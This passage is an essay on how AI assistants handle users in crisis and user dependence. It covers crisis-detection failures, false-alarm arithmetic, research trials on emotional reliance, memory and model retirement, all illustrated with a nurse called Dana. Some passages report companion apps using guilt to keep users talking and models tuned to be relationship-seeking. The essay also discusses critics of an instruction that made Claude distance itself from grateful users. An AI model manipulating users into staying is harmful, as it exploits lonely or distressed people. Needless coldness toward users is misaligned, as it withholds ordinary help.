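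The system also misses teenagers. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises to use teen mode for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that testers at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week. Some of the prompts stated that the user was 13, but ChatGPT never switched the accounts to teen mode.

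On teen accounts linked to a parent, ChatGPT is also supposed to alert the parent to serious danger. The testers got no alerts from new accounts, even after an hour of talk about self-harm. Fowler adds that OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, though some failures came well after that. The four alerts that did arrive came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Detection that depends on a long history may miss a crisis that someone is disclosing for the first time. When clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of responses before teen mode launched and 23% afterwards.

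Other companies mostly rely on what the user says in the current conversation. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude chats and displays a banner with crisis resources when the classifier flags one. It also flags fiction about suicide, so a novelist may see the banner. Google's Gemini directs users to a hotline when a chat suggests a crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

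### False alarms, surveillance and silence

None of the announcements by OpenAI described here includes a false-alarm rate, but a rough calculation shows why one matters. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and 9,985 others:

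P(at risk | flag) = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

When an alarm has a 12% chance of being right, showing a helpline banner is reasonable because anyone who doesn't need it can ignore it, but messaging a relative is not. If human reviewers keep 90% of the true alarms and dismiss 95% of the false ones, 71% of the remaining alarms are right (1,215 of 1,714). But no message would go to a relative for 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, because the detector missed them or a reviewer dismissed the alarm. These accuracies are invented. A company that knows the real ones should publish them so that users can decide whether to enrol.

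The surveillance objection is that a company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few people in danger, and then keeps notes on the worst moments of their lives. Keeping the notes for a limited time and allowing only one use for them reduce the harm. The company also shouldn't use the notes for advertising or ordinary personalisation, and users should be able to read and dispute them. OpenAI's announcement of safety summaries doesn't describe any way for users to see the summaries.

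The objection that people will stop confiding is the most serious, because a safeguard can't protect people if it stops them from speaking. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts. Some evidence supports this. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states in a 2014 paper and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%, though states that pass such laws may differ in other ways. Blanchard and Farber later questioned 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts, and 70% said they feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will.

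These clients feared losing control, so the best response is to leave users as much of it as possible. The company can explain in advance what will trigger a notification, let the user choose who gets it, and make sure that talking about suicide doesn't automatically trigger one. Some people will still say less. It would take data to tell whether notifications save more lives than are lost because people stay silent. Companies could start by tracking whether people stop mentioning suicide after they learn about the feature.

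### Dana's three messages

Dana's first message is "Third night in a row and I'm exhausted. What can I eat that isn't toast?" Nothing in it indicates danger. The assistant should suggest a quick meal and perhaps ask whether the tiredness lifts on her days off. Giving her a crisis line number would suggest that the assistant hadn't understood her, and might teach her to ignore the number.

Four nights later she writes, "I can't see this ever getting better. Sometimes I hope I won't wake up." Many people say this without intending to kill themselves, but the chance is now far above 1%. The assistant should set everything else aside:

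"I'm really sorry it feels this bad. When you say you hope you won't wake up, are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, please call or text 988 now, or call emergency services if you can't keep yourself safe. Are you at work? Is there someone nearby who could sit with you?"

The number should be for the country she is in. Her job is the only part of her profile that helps here, since a nurse on a night shift probably has colleagues close by. The assistant shouldn't suggest her partner, because it doesn't know whether she feels safe with him. It also shouldn't recommend months of therapy or a change of career at this moment. Jewell and colleagues propose that the more specific and severe the signs of current danger are, the more they should override stored patterns. So if Dana has a plan, the assistant's first priority is to connect her with a person. If she has thoughts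 but no plan, it can help her start a safety plan and decide whom to tell. If she says she has neither, it can believe her and ask what has made things feel hopeless.

She doesn't answer. The next afternoon she writes, "I'm fine now, sorry about last night. Can you do me a shopping list?" She may well be fine, since such feelings can pass quickly, but she has given no reason and the question is still open. A fitting reply would be:

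"No need to apologise, and I'm glad today feels better. I want to ask again because you said you sometimes hope you won't wake up. Have you had any thoughts of suicide today? If you'd rather not discuss it with me, is there someone else you could tell? You can call or text 988 at any hour. Your shopping list is below."

The reply includes the follow-up and next step that the assistant in the simulations often left out. It also gives Dana her list, so she doesn't have to discuss her feelings to get help with dinner. If she says she slept, talked to her sister and has booked a doctor's appointment, that is much better evidence than "I'm fine". If she ignores the question again, the assistant should let it go unless she gives another sign, because repeated questioning could drive her away and she might need the assistant on another night.

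The assistant can keep what she wrote in a temporary safety note, dated and in her own words, but it shouldn't add "suicidal" to her profile. If she asks whether it has kept a note, it should tell her.

A designer can test this by sending "I'm fine now, can you do me a shopping list?" from two invented users, one of whom wrote Dana's second message the day before. The assistant should check on that user and give the other only the list. A third user, who writes "this shift is killing me", should get sympathy without being referred to a hotline.

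## Limiting dependence and handling endings

If the assistant helps Dana through a bad night, she has a reason to open it the next night too. Relying on it this way isn't a problem in itself. Clients in a crisis rely on their therapists, and few therapists would object. The risks are that Dana can't manage without the assistant six months later, and that she is harmed if the company changes or removes it.

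### Reliance that helps and reliance that harms

A client who talks through a difficult phone call with her therapist and then makes the call is getting the help she came for. If she can no longer make any difficult call without talking to the therapist first, her reliance has weakened her judgement and become dependence. Reliance is also dependence when it weakens someone's skills or other relationships, or when they want to rely less on the help and can't.

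Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, see the loss of a skill as a problem only if the person needed it to understand their situation or to act on their own values. Someone with GPS, for example, can forget how to navigate by the stars and be no worse off. By that standard, Dana could safely forget how to plan a week of dinners, but not how to tell her partner that she is angry.

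Several ordinary features of therapy limit clients' reliance on it. Client and therapist agree on goals, so both can tell when the work is done. The client has to cope alone between sessions, and many therapists set tasks for those days, such as making a phone call the client has been avoiding. A 2010 meta-analysis by Nikolaos Kazantzis and colleagues found that therapy with such homework outperformed therapy without it by 0.48 standard deviations, which means about 68 in 100 clients with homework did better than the average client without it. Therapist and client also review from time to time whether therapy is still helping. Near the end they often space the sessions further apart, so the client can find out what they can handle while the therapist is still available.

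More contact is sometimes better, though. In a Dutch trial with 200 depressed adults, Sanne Bruijniks and colleagues (2020) found that twice-weekly sessions reduced depression more than weekly sessions did. Someone who attends twice a week to reach an agreed goal may be less dependent than someone who has come monthly for ten years and no longer knows what the sessions are for.

No reliable figure exists for how many therapy clients become dependent. The Negative Effects Questionnaire, which Alexander Rozental and colleagues published in 2016, lists 32 unwanted effects of therapy. Only two concern dependence, one on the treatment and one on the therapist. Clients mark whether each effect happened, how badly it affected them and whether they blame the treatment. In the original study, more than a third of the 653 participants reported added stress or anxiety. Statistical analysis grouped dependence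 separately from symptoms and complaints about quality, which suggests that clients can become dependent on a treatment that is otherwise going well.

A Dutch questionnaire on care dependency (Geurtzen et al., 2018) distinguishes between leaving decisions to the therapist, needing contact with them, and believing there is no alternative.

It is also unclear whether dependence causes worse results. The most distressed clients have the most reason to depend on a therapist, and many of them would finish therapy worse off than other clients even without that dependence.

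### Why surveys of heavy users prove little

Research on AI has the same difficulty. Diel and colleagues found 36 articles on emotional dependence on chatbots. Nineteen surveyed people once and looked for correlations, and only one was an experiment. Such surveys often find that heavy users are lonelier, but that can happen even if chatbots make nobody lonely. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are lonely, and 40% of them become heavy users, but only 10% of the rest do. Half of the heavy users will then be lonely, compared with 14% of the light users.

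One study in the review followed 3,843 adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. This fits the idea that unhappy people turn to chatbots to escape.

The questionnaires are weak too. Researchers adapted many of them from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and some don't distinguish needing a chatbot for work from needing it for company. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76% scored as lightly or moderately dependent, so the scale probably also measures ordinary habits.

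### What the randomised trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an emotionally engaging one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

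The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several differences between these groups, including that people who used voice became slightly less dependent than people who typed. In the revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, dependence or problematic use.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, but nobody was assigned to heavy use. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who falls out with a friend in the second week may both feel lonelier and chat more. Even the heaviest use was modest, at 28 minutes a day, and the average was about five. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than going without.

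A larger British trial varied the model's behaviour instead. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in a lasting bond, while the least was cold and formal. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own lives or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

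The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. People who used the relationship-seeking versions were also 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists associate this pattern of wanting something more while liking it less with addiction. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of this pattern. Relationship-seeking behaviour produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed, and one for every 11 when combined with personal conversations.

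The 23% figure is less alarming than it sounds. It counts people by the direction their ratings moved over four weeks, however small the change, so someone who grew slightly sadder on Fridays and slightly more bored would be included. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, so the trial doesn't show that it helped or harmed people. Talking about personal matters increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with talking about policy, and made people's emotional health very slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations).

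Companion chatbots aren't always habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming.

The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recruited 625 ChatGPT users, 84% of whom used it mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the shorter one, and those who took it saw more people in person. General well-being and time spent working didn't change. Among the 442 people who answered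 a survey two weeks after the break, those who had taken the longer one were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

The effect is small. A difference of 0.10 means that about 54 in 100 people who took the long break were less lonely than the average person who took the short one. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings. They had also all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users may never have signed up. The trial is still the most relevant one for Dana, who came to the assistant for recipes. Some participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. An assistant can replace these small exchanges even if it doesn't act like a friend.

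### What happens over a longer time

Four weeks is short compared with the years people may spend with an assistant. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being, though the links were weak. The study can't show which came first, because it measured current chatbot use, contact with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey.

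An assistant that keeps agreeing with its user may also affect the user's relationships with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) examined this in five studies, and its title states the main result. If Dana gets used to a listener who always takes her side, an argument with her partner may start to seem like more trouble than it is worth.

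Sharma and colleagues looked for warning signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A model rated each conversation on four levels, from none to severe, for features such as reliance, emotional attachment and treating the AI as an authority. Severe cases of each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also rated whether a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to do this, compared with under 1% of those on software.

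Much like Dana with her texts, some users had Claude write every message in a romance, sent them almost unchanged and came straight back for the next one. Others later regretted sending what Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Anthropic was studying its own product, and single conversations can't show how reliance grows over months. The ratings were also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is easy to achieve on a scale with only four levels.

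### What memory adds

Memory could make users more dependent on an assistant. They may grow attached to something that seems to know them, they may hesitate to start again with a different one, and the assistant can use what it remembers to contact them first.

Two trials have isolated the effect of memory. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants rated the model's recall of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 when it had memory and 33 when it didn't. With memory, it seemed slightly more of a friend (by 3 points) and more conscious (by 4.5 points), but memory made little difference to most other outcomes. A relationship-seeking manner had a much larger effect, and made even models without memory seem more personalised.

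Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested memory more directly at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people had daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes with a model about their relationships. For one group, the model remembered the earlier sessions. For another, it had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's life, and for the third it had neither. People felt closer to the model with each session, at the same rate in all three groups. In a test of over-reliance, the groups also accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions.

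Memory may have had subtler effects. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster when the model remembered them, though they didn't notice, and they accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions. These were exploratory results from many comparisons, so some may be due to chance. After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those in the questionnaire group were not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model with a file of facts about the user seems more like a machine, so it replaces human advisers less easily.

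Being remembered for a few weeks therefore seems to add little to attachment. We can't learn much from either trial about a profile that has grown for two years. Participants had nothing to lose by switching assistants, because the study's model was going to disappear anyway. Dana would have to explain her diet, her shifts and her partner again if she left. She might stay for that reason alone, even if she felt no attachment and a rival worked better. A company could measure this effect by asking long-term users for consent, switching memory off for a random half of those who agree, and comparing how the two halves cope.

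Neither trial tested proactive contact. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, which prepares daily updates for some subscribers based on their chats and memory. Reminding Dana about a dentist's appointment is useful, but asking how things went with her partner would bring her back to a conversation she might have wanted to leave behind. Between sessions, therapists usually wait for the client to get in touch, though they sometimes make contact after a crisis. An assistant could follow the same rule by sending only messages the user has asked for.

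### Designing against dependence

Kirk and colleagues' results suggest changing the model's manner first. Users' attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and fell at higher levels. The median model released in 2025 was already close to that peak, and relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale since 2023. Users' ratings won't correct this, because people rate the warmer model highly at first. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with more potential to disempower people also got more thumbs-up than average. A company needs to ask users again after a month, because by then Kirk and colleagues' participants had grown fonder of the more formal versions.

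**Break reminders** are easy to build, and ChatGPT has shown them during long sessions since August 2025. But time spent using AI is a crude measure of dependence. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had had an account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not. A reminder after an hour would interrupt Dana while she compares mortgages, but not during the five minutes she now spends every evening having the assistant write a text to her partner.

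**Handing work back** has better evidence, at least for learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students help from GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, but once they lost access they scored 17% worse on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. Hints would be irritating for tasks the user doesn't want to learn, so if Dana asks for a lasagne recipe, the assistant should just give it to her.

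Companies and researchers also test for behaviour that might encourage dependence. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 97% of the time on its automated test of emotional reliance, up from 50%. Outside clinicians found only 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, which suggests that the automated test had become too easy.

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in whole therapy conversations with simulated patients. Another model scored them from 1 to 6 on five aspects, including professional boundaries and problems specific to AI. All 12 averaged below 4, and they did worse in longer conversations and with more severely ill patients. The scores are imprecise, partly because psychologists disagree about what good therapy looks like. When four psychologists ranked the same conversations, the correlations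 between their rankings were between 0.12 and 0.39, and the automated judge agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other.

A simulated patient can't become dependent, so a low score on such a benchmark shows only that a model behaves in ways that might encourage dependence. Researchers have to follow real users over time to find out whether that behavior does encourage it.

### Anthropic's instruction and its critics

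When Anthropic extended Claude's memory to more users in October 2025, it added instructions for Claude to be especially careful not to let users become attached to it, dependent on it or too familiar with it, because Claude could only be an AI assistant. The instructions also listed signs of dependence, including a user's remark that talking to Claude helps.

Critics thought the instructions were misplaced because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the least sycophantic models of its time, and limits on conversation length already guarded against the worst cases. A user who says that talking to the model helps is giving it an ordinary compliment. If the model responds by becoming distant, it may hurt the people the instructions were meant to protect, especially those who have nobody else.

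Some critics also worried about the instruction's effect on the model. They thought it required Claude to act on a falsehood, because people plainly use Claude as more than an assistant. Others feared that training a model to behave like a person while keeping everyone at a distance would make it callous in other situations too. One suggestion was to have separate software look for signs of dependence, so that ordinary conversations would be unaffected.

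The two trials support part of this criticism. Memory added little to attachment in either, so its introduction was a weak reason for a new rule. Coldness also has a drawback. Among Kirk and colleagues' participants who chose to say goodbye to their model at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

But the same study supports Anthropic's aim, because relationship-seeking made people more attached and brought them no lasting benefit. Therapists also keep a professional distance, and good ones do it without seeming cold. The worry about the model's character is harder to assess because none of these experiments tested it. Separate software would avoid spoiling ordinary conversations, but it would also raise false alarms.

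The instruction's main fault was its wording. Anthropic could have limited it to the model's own conduct, for example by telling the model not to say it misses users and not to discourage them from leaving. That would have achieved most of the instruction's purpose without treating gratitude as a symptom of dependence.

### When the therapist or the model goes away

Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists end therapy when the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. They normally discuss the ending with the client beforehand and suggest other providers where appropriate. They must also make reasonable plans for interruptions such as illness or retirement. They may end therapy at once if a client threatens them, but a therapist who stops replying to someone in need can face a complaint of abandonment.

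AI companies have no comparable professional duty, and sudden endings have deeply distressed some users. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion that its operator shut down. The users compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate the companion on other systems. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports similar distress among users of Replika, another companion, when company policies or technical changes abruptly changed the relationship.

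The largest case involved a general-purpose assistant. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, with almost no warning. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or a collaborator, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

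Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the 2025 protest. Some users had built their work around the old model, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai found that users' lack of choice about losing it was a major reason private complaints became a campaign. These users hadn't lost their profiles, because ChatGPT's memories carry over from one model to the next. They missed the old model's manner, which fits the finding that manner affects attachment more than memory does.

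A company can't keep every model running forever, but it can retire one with care for its users. Two weeks is a short time to adjust for someone who has confided in a model for a year. Keeping both models available for a few months would let people get used to the new one while they could still go back. The company can also explain beforehand how the new model will differ, and give the names of services staffed by people to users who rely on the old model for support.

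Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how popular companion apps responded when people said goodbye, and found that more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt to keep users talking. An assistant should say goodbye and let the user leave.

### Taking the profile elsewhere

A client who changes therapists can ask the old one to send a summary to the new one. Users of AI assistants can do something similar. Anthropic, for example, provides a prompt that people can paste into another assistant to get a list of what it has stored about them, which they can then import into Claude. This makes switching easier and so reduces one kind of dependence.

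European law helps only in part. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people get a copy of the data they have provided, in a format other software can read. According to the EU regulators' guidelines, this right covers data a service has observed, such as the times of Dana's messages, but not what it has inferred from them, such as the guess that she avoids conflict with her partner.

That gap may help Dana. If a new assistant received the guess as a plain sentence, without the record of its evidence, the guess would look like something she had said. An export should therefore include that record, and Dana should choose which entries to take. The new assistant should treat imported inferences as unconfirmed, much as a careful therapist reads a predecessor's formulation and then makes up their own mind.

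When she leaves, she may also want the old company to delete everything. Export and deletion should be separate steps, so that she can check that the copy works before the company deletes the original.

### Dana's nights

Suppose that in September Dana used the assistant two or three times a week, mostly for recipes. By December she uses it on every shift, often for an hour at about 3 a.m. What the assistant has replaced and whether she could do without it are better signs of dependence than her hours of use, which may have risen just because she is working more nights.

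| Sign over several months | How it might look for Dana | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More use, with the rest of life intact | An hour a night on recipes and a course she is taking | None |
| The same task passes entirely to the assistant | She used to ask for comments on her texts to her partner and now asks for the whole text | Ask for her rough version first, and edit that |
| Repeated requests for the same reassurance | She asks every night whether she has upset him | Answer briefly, then ask what she concluded last time |
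| Less contact with people | She mentions that she no longer eats with her colleagues | Ask whether she misses it, and suggest taking one question to them |
| Failed attempts to cut down | She keeps writing that she meant to stop an hour ago | Offer a stopping time that she sets, and end replies without a new question |
| Distress when the assistant is unavailable | She couldn't decide what to do about a row during an outage | Help her list people and steps she can turn to without it |

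Each sign is measured against Dana's own habits a few months earlier, because a novelist and a nurse will have very different habits. None of the signs is proof, since she may have stopped eating with her colleagues because the canteen closed. The assistant should ask her before it draws a conclusion, and it shouldn't write "dependent on the assistant" in her profile.

Tracking someone for months is also a form of surveillance, even if the purpose is kind. The company should ask Dana, as a therapist would, whether she wants periodic reviews. If she agrees, the reviews can start from her own goals. The assistant might ask what she would like to be able to do without it, and she might say she wants to write to her partner herself.

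The next time she asks for a text, it could reply:

"You said you'd like to write these yourself. What do you want him to know? You can type it however it comes out, and I'll help you tidy it. If you're too tired tonight, I'll write this one and you can try the next."

The last sentence matters because she has asked for help and may have four patients waiting. If she chooses the finished text every time, the assistant can ask at the next review whether she still wants the goal, and drop the goal if she doesn't. If after a month she writes to her partner without help but still spends an hour a night asking about soup, the assistant has no reason to discourage her.
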